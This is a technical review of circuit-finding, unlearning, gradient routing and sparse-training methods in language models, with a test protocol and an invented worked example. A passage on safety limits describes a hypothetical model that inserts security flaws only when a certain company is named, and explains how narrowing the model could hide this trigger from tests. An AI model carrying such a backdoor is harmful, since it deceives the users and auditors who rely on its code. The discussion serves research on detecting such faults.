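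The researchers reduced the connections that many sheaves shared to a core of three, which chose the right name 86.7% of the time with everything else set to zero. The first connection runs from the input to the first feed-forward block, the second from that block to the information that one attention head copies, and the third from that head to the output. This head is one of the two that *Copy Suppression* found to lower the score of a copied name.

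With its other inputs at zero, the head has no information about which positions to attend to, so it presumably attends to all of them equally. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John appears twice, so the head would lower John's score more than Mary's, and the core would predict Mary. If this is right, the core's three connections solve the task by counting how often each name appears, whereas the full model has heads that find the right name and copy it. An accurate account of the core would then be wrong as an account of GPT-2.

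Different connections don't always mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found 75 circuits in five models for a copying task, in which a model sees "A B C D", later sees "A B C", and should predict D. They varied how common the tokens were in the models' training data and repeated each search three times. The circuits had different connections, but those found on rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Internal signals were also interchangeable between conditions. The same tests did find a difference in small transformers that used two different rules, so they weren't too weak to detect one.

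In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes that this explains the disagreement between circuits in general. Mahale collected 7,561 circuits for the name task in GPT-2 by varying the search method, the ablation, the measure of success and other settings. The median pair shared 4% of their connections. The circuits also got different examples right. Their agreement score (Cohen's kappa) was 0.015, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

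The two findings are compatible. Makou and colleagues mainly varied the data, whereas Mahale also varied the method. Many of Mahale's smallest circuits were also right only about half the time, so low agreement among them is unsurprising. But agreement was still close to chance among circuits that were right 95% of the time, so even accurate circuits tended to fail on different examples. To tell whether two circuits use the same mechanism, a researcher has to check whether the signals inside one work in the other.

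### Faithfulness depends on the test

A high faithfulness score is limited evidence that what remains is the original mechanism, because the score depends partly on how the researcher calculates it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seemingly insignificant changes to the ablation method could alter scores greatly. They conclude that the choice of ablation helps determine what task the circuit has to perform. The earlier comparison of arithmetic and grammar circuits had this problem, because signals from another sum supplied part of what the arithmetic circuit was supposed to compute.

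The result also depends on which connections the test keeps. If a circuit consists of particular connections, the strict test keeps only those. A looser test keeps every outgoing connection of each component that the circuit uses as a source. Makou and colleagues found that the looser test could raise a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A model narrowed by pruning neurons keeps all the connections between the surviving neurons, so its accuracy supports a claim about those neurons but not about any particular set of connections between them.

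Comparing a group of components with random ones is necessary, but a group that passes this test may still carry no information about the answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons that affected a small Qwen model's answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The group had a similar effect on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' outputs with their outputs on other capital questions, the answers barely changed. The neurons produced nearly the same values for every question, so the model depended on them but got no detectable information from them about the particular question.

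A group of neurons that responds the same way to every sum could pass an ablation test for addition. To check for this, researchers can replace the neurons' outputs with those from a different sum and see whether the model's answer changes to match.

Yavuz also tested whether all 12 neurons in a group were necessary, using questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Copying 12 neurons' outputs from a question about the main character changed the answer from Scar to Simba. In one model, four of the 12 were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each change it alone. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for that comparison after seeing some of the data.

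### Cases where location mattered

Despite these problems, researchers can sometimes use what they learn about a mechanism in the original model to predict what training will do. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) trained three models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They trained only selected components and compared ways of selecting them. Causal tracing selects components by their effect on the final answer, which tends to favour those that extract the sport from the residual stream and turn it into words. The alternative was to select the feed-forward layers that look up the sport and add it to the stream. They found these layers by checking where a simple classifier could first read the sport from the model's internal vectors.

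The researchers then applied Deeb and Roger's retraining test to each model, using half the athletes. Retraining restored up to 63% of the forgotten information in models where unlearning had changed components chosen by causal tracing, and about 20% where it had changed the lookup layers. Classifiers could still identify the true sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the causal-tracing models, but did much less well on the lookup models. The methods trained similar numbers of weights, and randomly selected components did not match the lookup layers either. There would be little reason to expect the lookup layers to do so much better if they were just one of many equally good explanations.

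This is good evidence that researchers can locate a real mechanism, but this one stored facts, and Guo and colleagues had to analyse it partly by hand. Their relearning test was informative for only one of their editing tasks. In the others, the information came back too easily or not at all, regardless of which components they had trained.

Locating a circuit may help less with skills than with facts. When *Navigating by Old Maps* tested unlearning on facts about hazardous biology, selecting components by circuit did slightly better than selecting them at random, with forgetting scores of 0.736 and 0.716. On the repeated-pattern task, the scores were almost equal, at 0.955 and 0.952. The researchers suggest that factual circuits move less because they rely more on feed-forward blocks. Addition is also a skill, and selecting by circuit gave no clear advantage in their arithmetic test.

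Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*. They found the point where a model's wrong solution to a maths problem departed from a right one, then looked for components that favoured the right next token when their output was doubled. Training only those components raised a two-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on school maths problems from 41.1% to 52.5%. The training changed 1.59% of the components and had little effect on the model's scores on tests of other abilities.

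So training a small part of a model can be enough to improve a skill. But in five of eight comparisons, the same training did better when applied to every component, reaching 53.2% for that Gemma model. The selection method finds components that help when amplified, but the model may not normally rely on them. To support the claim that these components are the mechanism for maths, Prakash and colleagues would need to compare them with random sets of the same size and ablate them in the original model.

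### A test protocol

The following protocol combines these lessons for a model narrowed by pruning and recovery training. Before starting, the researcher should choose the ablation method, the measures and the passing scores, and set aside some sums for the final test.

1. **Find the survivors in the original.** A neuron that survived pruning has a known position in the original model, so the researcher can mark it there. If other methods produced the narrowed model, the researcher must first find the components that it uses for addition. A student trained from random weights has no matching positions, so only the comparison of signals in step 4 applies.
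2. **Ablate the survivors in the original.** Accuracy should fall much further than when the researcher ablates random components of the same number and kind. The researcher should use both average outputs and outputs from other sums. Ablating components in pairs or larger groups also matters. In GPT-2, removing any one of the three core connections left accuracy on the name task at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%.
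3. **Ablate everything else in the original.** The survivors should still add with their original weights, before any recovery training. This shows how much of the narrowed model's ability the training supplied. Random sets of equal size again provide the comparison.
4. **Swap signals between the models.** The researcher runs the narrowed model on one sum, copies a component's output into the original while it processes another sum, and checks whether the answer changes as it would if the signal had come from the original. The same test should work in the other direction.
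5. **Repeat the whole procedure.** At least five runs should use different random seeds, forget-set samples and pruning orders. One further run should penalise the reuse of components from earlier runs. If that run also produces a good addition model, the survivors are not the only candidate.

For step 4, the researcher needs sums that differ in one intermediate result. In 47 + 58 the units produce a carry, and in 41 + 58 they don't. If a group of neurons in the original signals the carry, copying its output from the first sum into the second should change the answer from 99 to 109. Changing the answer to 105 would be less informative, because the copied signal might simply contain the first sum's answer. The result can be expressed as

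transfer = (p_narrowed − p_random) / (p_original − p_random)

where each p is the share of trials in which the original gives the predicted wrong answer. The subscript shows whether the copied signal came from the relevant neurons in the narrowed model, from random neurons in that model, or from the original's own carry neurons. A transfer of 1 means that the narrowed model's signal works as well as the original's, and 0 means that it works no better than a random one.

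If the matching neurons don't transfer, the researcher can try other groups in the narrowed model. A match elsewhere suggests that the mechanism moved, but the researcher needs to check it on sums left out of the search, because trying enough groups will eventually produce a match by chance. Training may also have changed how the model represents the carry. A linear conversion between the two models could correct for this, but a more powerful one might learn to do the addition itself.

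| Survivors alone in the original | Original without the survivors | Swapped signals | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add well | Fails far more than with random ablation | Work at the same components | The original mechanism survived |
| Add poorly | Little worse than with random ablation | Don't work anywhere | Replacement |
| Add poorly or partly | Somewhat worse than with random ablation | Work at different components | Relocation |
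| Add well | Little worse than with random ablation | May work | Selection of a rival subnetwork |

These patterns are only guides, because real results will often be mixed. For example, backup components can hide the effect of an ablation and make the original mechanism look like a different one.

### A high score with the wrong mechanism

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher prunes a model to 1,000 feed-forward neurons, leaves the attention heads in place, and trains it briefly on sums. The original model scored 99.0% on the test sums, and the narrowed model scores 98.1%, with no large drop in any carry group. The narrowed model has lost French, Python and the other abilities in the forget set, and relearns them slowly. The researcher claims that the 1,000 neurons are the original's addition circuit, then runs the protocol.

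| Test | The 1,000 survivors | 1,000 random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after pruning to these neurons and recovery training | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| Accuracy of the original with only these neurons active | 21% | 4% |
| Accuracy of the original without these neurons | 96.3% | 97.8% |

The first row weakens the claim, because recovery training can turn a random set of neurons into an addition model that is almost as good. In the second row, the surviving neurons do better than random ones, so pruning did find something useful, but most of the narrowed model's accuracy came from training. The third row gives a necessity score, as defined in the first section, of (97.8 − 96.3) / 99.0, or about 0.015, which means the original model barely needs these neurons.

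The researcher then finds 40 neurons in the original model that signal a carry. Copying their output between pairs of problems, such as from 47 + 58 into 41 + 58, produces the predicted wrong answer 84% of the time. Pruning removed all but three of these neurons. Copying the output of the best-matching group in the narrowed model produces the predicted answer 6% of the time, and copying that of random neurons does so 5% of the time, so the transfer is (6 − 5) / (84 − 5), or about 0.01.

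Further study shows that the narrowed model never calculates a carry. It estimates the total, separately works out the last digit, and picks the number that fits both. For 47 + 58, it gives a number near 105 that ends in 5. This method works, and a researcher could describe it accurately, but the original model uses a different one. The tests support only the claim that a network containing these 1,000 neurons can learn to add.

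Suppose instead that the survivors had scored 95% in the second row, with the third row unchanged. They could then add with their original weights, but the original model would still hardly depend on them. That would suggest a rival subnetwork, and the researcher would have to look elsewhere for the one the original model mainly uses.

### Limits on safety claims

A mechanism that passes every test may still not be the only way the original model produces the behaviour. Suppose a company isolates the components that its model uses to write phishing emails and disables them in the original, which then fails on the company's test prompts. Another subnetwork might still write such emails from different prompts. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, the three-connection core seemed indispensable when the researchers searched for sheaves that did the whole name task. But the task's prompts came in two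 word orders, and the researchers found sheaves without the core that worked for each order alone. A component can therefore seem essential on a mixed test set even when the model can do without it on particular kinds of prompt.

The original model may also behave differently outside the task data. Jain and colleagues compare a model's abilities to an electronic circuit that adds 8-bit numbers and gives wrong answers when the numbers are too large. A mechanism that explains two-digit addition might fail on three-digit sums, or the original model might use a different mechanism for them. The same uncertainty applies to a safety mechanism, such as the one that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, when users write in a language the researcher didn't test.

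Good behaviour in the narrowed model is especially weak evidence about the original, because unlearning may have removed whatever triggers the bad behaviour. For example, a model might insert security flaws into code only when the prompt mentions a certain company. If a researcher makes it unlearn everything except programming, it may no longer recognise the company's name. The narrowed model would then write safe code in every test, even though the original would still be dangerous.

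Bad behaviour in the narrowed model can be more informative than good behaviour. If the narrowed model inserts the flaws, and the same components produce them in the original model with its weights unchanged, the researcher has found a real mechanism for the behaviour. One such mechanism is enough to show that the original is unsafe, whereas showing that it is safe would require ruling out every mechanism that could produce the flaws.

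If companies submitted circuits as evidence, regulators could also receive different descriptions of the same behaviour, depending on the analysis. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. Mahale translated each of the 7,561 GPT-2 circuits into a standard statement like one a provider might file, describing which layers the circuit mainly used and how widely it was spread. Two analyses chosen at random produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of analyses, placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common, produced by 28.5%, placed it in late layers.

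Part of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Random sets of connections disagreed more often under the same conditions, so the circuits weren't meaningless. The study covers one small model and one task, so the figures may differ for the systems regulators care about.

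Mahale proposes that a provider list the reasonable ways to do the analysis, run them all, and file a statement only if a large enough share of them agree. The most lenient threshold in the study was 80%, about twice the level of agreement it found. This rule would stop a provider from trying many settings and reporting only the one that places a dangerous behaviour in components the provider has already disabled. Agreement wouldn't show that the statement was true, because all the analyses could miss the same route.

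## Training models so that tasks come apart

The methods described so far start from a finished model and have to work with the structure that ordinary training produced. If addition and French use the same neurons, a researcher can report the overlap but can't do much about it. A researcher who hasn't trained the model yet can design the training so that a task's circuit ends up in a known place, or has so few parts that a person can examine them all.

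### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to control which examples change which weights. They multiply the gradient passing back through a neuron by a mask, m, which can differ from one piece of text to the next. If a is the neuron's output, they replace it during training with

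m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The total is always a, so the mask doesn't affect the model's predictions. It only determines whether the text can change the weights that feed the neuron (m = 1) or not (m = 0).

To remove an ability, they first expand the model by adding neurons to some layers. They then train it from scratch. On text that involves the unwanted ability, they route most of the learning to the added neurons by weakening or blocking learning in the original neurons of those layers. Finally, they ablate (delete) the added neurons and train the model briefly on other text to repair the damage.

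Their main test used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted it to forget the stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the total. They compared routing with data filtering, which means training a new model without the unwanted stories. Filtering resisted relearning best when they labelled every forest story. When they left some unlabelled, routing removed more than filtering did, but it made the model worse at the other stories.

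Cloud and colleagues attribute the result to what they call absorption. Training on the labelled stories builds features about forests in the extra neurons. These features also help to predict the unlabelled forest stories, so training is less likely to build the same features elsewhere. In another model, they routed one token, "California", to a single dimension of the residual stream, and tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" lined up with that dimension too.

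The results were less clear in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, where Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology tokens to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 on hazardous biology text. After 32 steps of repair training on web text and a little retraining on biology, the loss was 0.03 above its original value on web text and 0.18 above it on biology. The loss on biology had then risen more than the loss on web text, but only after the kind of recovery training that casts doubt on premise 3.

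### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) introduces a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves some attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. SGTM computes all gradients normally, then discards those for weights that the current text should not update.

| Training text | While the model predicts | Weights that learn |
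|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Everything runs | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as wanted | The reserved weights are zero | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | Everything runs | All |

Because the model practises wanted text with the reserved weights at zero, deleting them after training does less damage.

In the first experiment, a 64-million-parameter model read stories in English and Spanish, and Spanish was the unwanted language. The reserved part was small, with one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer. Shilov and colleagues left some of the Spanish unlabelled and measured how much of it leaked into the rest of the model:

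leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

In one run, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. With the reserved part deleted, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, which gives a leakage of about 0.007. For data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny.

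The second experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The labels had realistic errors, because an automatic classifier supplied them and articles on other subjects also contain some biology. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. All three methods left the model about as bad at biology as a model trained ordinarily with 5% of the computing or less. In the table of side effects, a loss of 38% means that ordinary training could have reached the same performance with 38% less computing, and a negative loss means that the model did better than the ordinary one.

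| Method | Loss on related subjects | Loss on general knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| SGTM | 38% | 5% | 350 |

A model that had unlearned biology through RMU, the method that scrambles internal vectors, relearned it in 50 steps. The SGTM model took seven times as long, which only matched the strictly filtered model. For premise 2, the comparison with filtering is more useful, because a filtered model has seen little biology that could remain hidden in it. The SGTM model's slightly worse general knowledge might also have slowed its relearning. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, so that all the models started relearning with equal general knowledge, the SGTM model took about as long as the weakly filtered one.

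### Reserving a place for addition

These experiments remove one subject and keep the rest. Circuit isolation requires the reverse, but swapping the roles in SGTM doesn't work. Suppose a researcher labels all the training text, marks only sums as wanted, and reserves most of the network for everything else. The reserved part is then inactive while the model trains on sums, and other text cannot change the weights outside it. Removing the reserved part therefore leaves the equivalent of a small network trained only on sums, and studying that network would not show how a model also trained on French does addition.

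It makes more sense to reserve a small module for addition and let it use the rest of the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built models of this kind so that developers could give sensitive knowledge only to approved users. Each layer has a large core block and a small module for each special subject:

output = core(h) + m_1 × module_1(h) + m_2 × module_2(h) + …

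Here h is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module both run. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time.

In an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, switching modules off gave nearly the same results as training separate models on filtered data. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, switching modules off removed more than filtering did. The model then performed on the removed subjects about as well as a model trained normally with 60% of the compute, compared with 85% for filtering. Removal improved as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

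With a module for addition, a researcher could turn its m down gradually and check whether the model gets worse only at sums. Roland and colleagues did this with their own modules, and core performance stayed the same. This tests necessity more cleanly than ablating neurons selected by a score. But the module wouldn't contain the whole addition circuit. It could rely on the core to read digits or copy numbers, and the core would also have learned directly from some of the sums. The researcher would still have to find the parts of the circuit in the core by pruning, with the usual problems.

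Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when abilities overlap heavily. Forcing it can also change how the model does the task. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits. A network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 could also reconstruct 5 to 9, so the two groups naturally share features. By routing gradients and penalising large values in the compressed code, the researchers made each half of the code represent a different group. The network then had separate parts for tasks that it could have handled together under ordinary training. Separating addition from subtraction this way might produce something easy to study but unlike anything in an ordinary model.

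Routing can also start from an existing model, but then it controls only what the model learns next. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports the largest uses so far, on models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. Routing during fine-tuning could isolate a behavior that the model learns at that stage, but it wouldn't move an addition circuit that formed in pretraining.

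### Weight-sparse transformers

Gradient routing controls which parts of a model learn a task, but the circuit within those parts can be as densely connected as in any other model. Gao and colleagues instead trained transformers to have very few connections. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder for training to spread one concept over many neurons.

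They then searched for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue Python code. They used trained on/off switches, as in edge pruning, but put them on nodes instead of connections. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

Besides the circuit for quotation marks described at the start, they traced one that determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two.

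1. Each opening bracket writes a signal into the residual stream, and an attention head in layer 2 picks it up.
2. That head attends equally to all the tokens so far, so its output is the average of the signal. More opening brackets make the average higher.
3. A head in layer 4 acts as a threshold. If the average is high enough, it raises the score of the double bracket.

The circuit has seven nodes and four edges, and it predicts an error that could not be predicted from the task score. Two opening brackets average to 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.025 over 80, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues found that even the unpruned model does this. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment above the list. An explanation that predicts the full model's mistakes on new inputs is much more likely to be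 right than one that only reproduces its correct answers.

The diagram, however, is simpler than the model. Gao and colleagues removed some redundant components by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The six channels in the circuit also have 283 connections to the rest of the network, most of which are not involved in this task. Isolating the circuit still required examples of the task, as it does in an ordinary model.

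Single weights are also easier to interpret in sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes an automated method that found explanations for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights with a large effect on predictions, compared with 0–3% in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary one of similar ability, for both training and use. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save them little work. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, larger models were more capable and had simpler circuits. But when Barez and colleagues reviewed the field in November 2026, nobody had yet kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the largest AI models are far bigger than that.

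### Misleading circuits in sparse models

Even in a sparse model, pruning can find a circuit that the model doesn't use. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on children's stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary model on two of three tasks, and the advantage was weaker on the third. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

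Drori then invented a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Rita went to the woods", the model had to continue with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Choosing which nodes to delete is a kind of training, and with enough nodes to choose from, it can produce abilities the full model never had.

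Some nodes also changed roles. In one circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, which it didn't do in the full model. In another, a head that normally focuses on the name attended equally to every word, because pruning had removed the parts that direct its attention. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes responded almost only to names.

The clearest failure came from sentences like "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". A model can use Leo's gender or choose the opposite of Mia's. Drori pruned one model 100 times on sentences in which the two people had different genders. Both rules work on such sentences, so low loss on them didn't show which rule a circuit used. The circuit reached the target loss in 77 runs, but many of these circuits had kept the opposite-gender rule and got nearly every sentence wrong when the two people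 had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those sentences right.

These results are evidence against the pruning more than against sparse training. Drori set deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, but later suggested that averages might have been more faithful. The final rescaling step may be one cause, because it amplifies whatever signal remains after pruning. Keeping the rescaling at its original values led to larger circuits, which handled the same-gender sentences better in one model but worse in another.

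A commenter on Drori's post proposed a harder test. After the researcher chooses a circuit, an optimiser searches for discarded nodes that make the circuit fail when switched back on. It must use the same set of nodes for a whole batch of prompts, so it can't exploit accidents in single prompts. If the discarded nodes are irrelevant, switching some back on should do little harm, but an accidental circuit may depend on a particular set of nodes being absent. This test would suit any narrowed model that still has its original weights.

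### Bridges to ordinary models

A faithful circuit in a sparse model may not describe how ordinary models do the same task. Gao and colleagues give some indirect evidence that the two kinds of model are similar, since both have trouble predicting the same tokens. The correlation between their losses on single tokens was 0.93, almost the same as the 0.94 between two ordinary models that started from different random weights. But some tokens are hard for any model to predict, so the correlation is weak evidence that the mechanisms match.

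Their more direct approach is to train a sparse model to pair with an existing ordinary one. Before every attention or feed-forward block, one bridge converts the ordinary model's internal vector into the sparse model's form, and another converts in the opposite direction. Training rewards the pair for matching the ordinary model's predictions when a run starts in one model and switches through a bridge to the other.

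Gao and colleagues tested two pairs that shared the same four-layer ordinary model. In the first pair's sparse model, they found a channel that tracks whether a string opened with a single or a double quotation mark. They changed its value from double to single, sent the change across the bridge, and added it to the ordinary model's vectors. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second pair, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line began with a word such as "while" and so should end in a colon. The probability of a colon also rose, but less steeply.

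This resembles the test of swapping signals between a narrowed model and its original, and it supports a similar conclusion. The ordinary model represents the type of quotation mark in a form that the bridge can reach, but it may combine that information with other signals in its own way. Some success was to be expected, because the researchers chose the channels by hand and the training had rewarded the two models for agreeing. A good next test would be whether the ordinary model makes the same mistakes as the sparse one. If an ordinary model closes long nested lists correctly, it must be doing something other than averaging the brackets.

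Training a partner for a whole large model would take too much compute. Gao and colleagues suggest training one only on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. That would resemble circuit isolation, with the partner taking the place of the narrowed model. It would also raise the same question, since a partner trained only on refusals could learn to reproduce them by a different mechanism from the large model's.

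### Making an existing model sparser

It is cheaper to take a finished model and make it sparser. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this for attention. They put a gate on every link through which one token can read from another, and trained the model to

minimise the expected number of open links, while keeping the prediction loss at or below τ

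where τ is close to the original model's loss. GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its links, and its loss went from 3.48 to about 3.50. A seven-billion-parameter model, OLMo, kept 0.44%, and its loss went from 2.25 to about 2.29. Explaining 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right letter in a copying task took 61 attention heads before this training and nine afterwards. Across several tasks, the circuits had between 5 and 97 times fewer edges.

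Draye and colleagues also trained two small transformers on two-digit addition, one with a penalty on open links and one without, and both learned to add. In the sparse model, the first layer attended to the two digits to be added, and the next layer attended to the carry only when there was one. In the ordinary model, attention was spread over so many tokens that no such procedure was visible. The two models may use the same procedure, with attention more concentrated in the sparse one, or the penalty may have led the sparse model to a different procedure.

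The same doubt applies to GPT-2. Draye and colleagues also trained it to match the original model's predictions, but the training could still reorganise its connections. The heads keep their positions, however, so a researcher can run the protocol's ablation tests on the same nine heads in the original GPT-2.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, stay closer to the original weights. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices, A and B, that consist mostly of zeros. For an input h, the output becomes a sum of separate paths:

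h W ≈ (h · a_1) b_1 + (h · a_2) b_2 + …

Column a_i of A determines which few numbers path i reads, and row b_i of B determines where the path writes. A researcher can switch off any path without changing the others. Yan and colleagues choose A and B to reproduce the matrix's outputs on a small sample of text, so they can replace a matrix without retraining the model.

They tested this on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B and generally needed fewer connections to explain a task than rival methods that had used over 100 times as much data. In the largest model, though, they replaced only one matrix. When they replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2, the small errors added up, and they had to train the nonzero values to correct them. They also measured how well a circuit works against the model with the replacement, not the original, so a circuit could score perfectly even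 if the two models add differently. Replacing a single matrix leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so any such difference should be fairly easy to find.

### Choosing this route

Special training makes the most sense when the specially trained model is the one people will use. If a developer trains a model with a removable module and releases it, tests of the module apply directly to the product. Roland and colleagues trained theirs with the same amount of compute as an ordinary model, so compute is less of an obstacle than it is for sparse weights. They don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation, so a developer would have to repeat the tests on the final version.

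A sparse model is a better choice for someone who wants to know how a transformer could do a task at all. The bracket circuit gives researchers a specific mechanism to look for in an ordinary model, which is easier than searching thousands of neurons without a hypothesis. For addition, a researcher might train a small sparse model, find the signal for a carry, and look for a similar signal in the ordinary model. The finding applies to the ordinary model only if the signal there passes the swapping and ablation tests described earlier.

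Researchers could also use specially trained models to test the methods in earlier sections. One researcher could route addition into a known module, give the model to a colleague who doesn't know where the module is, and see whether pruning finds it. Tasks are more entangled in ordinary models, so a method that fails this test is unlikely to work on them, and a method that passes may still not work.

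To explain why an existing model did something, researchers should start by studying that model rather than specially training a new one. Suppose a company's model has begun to write insecure code. A new model trained with a separate module for programming might never develop the fault, or might develop it for another reason. The company should first trace and ablate components in the faulty model. If those components are too entangled to interpret, it should use sparse replacements for the model's weight matrices.
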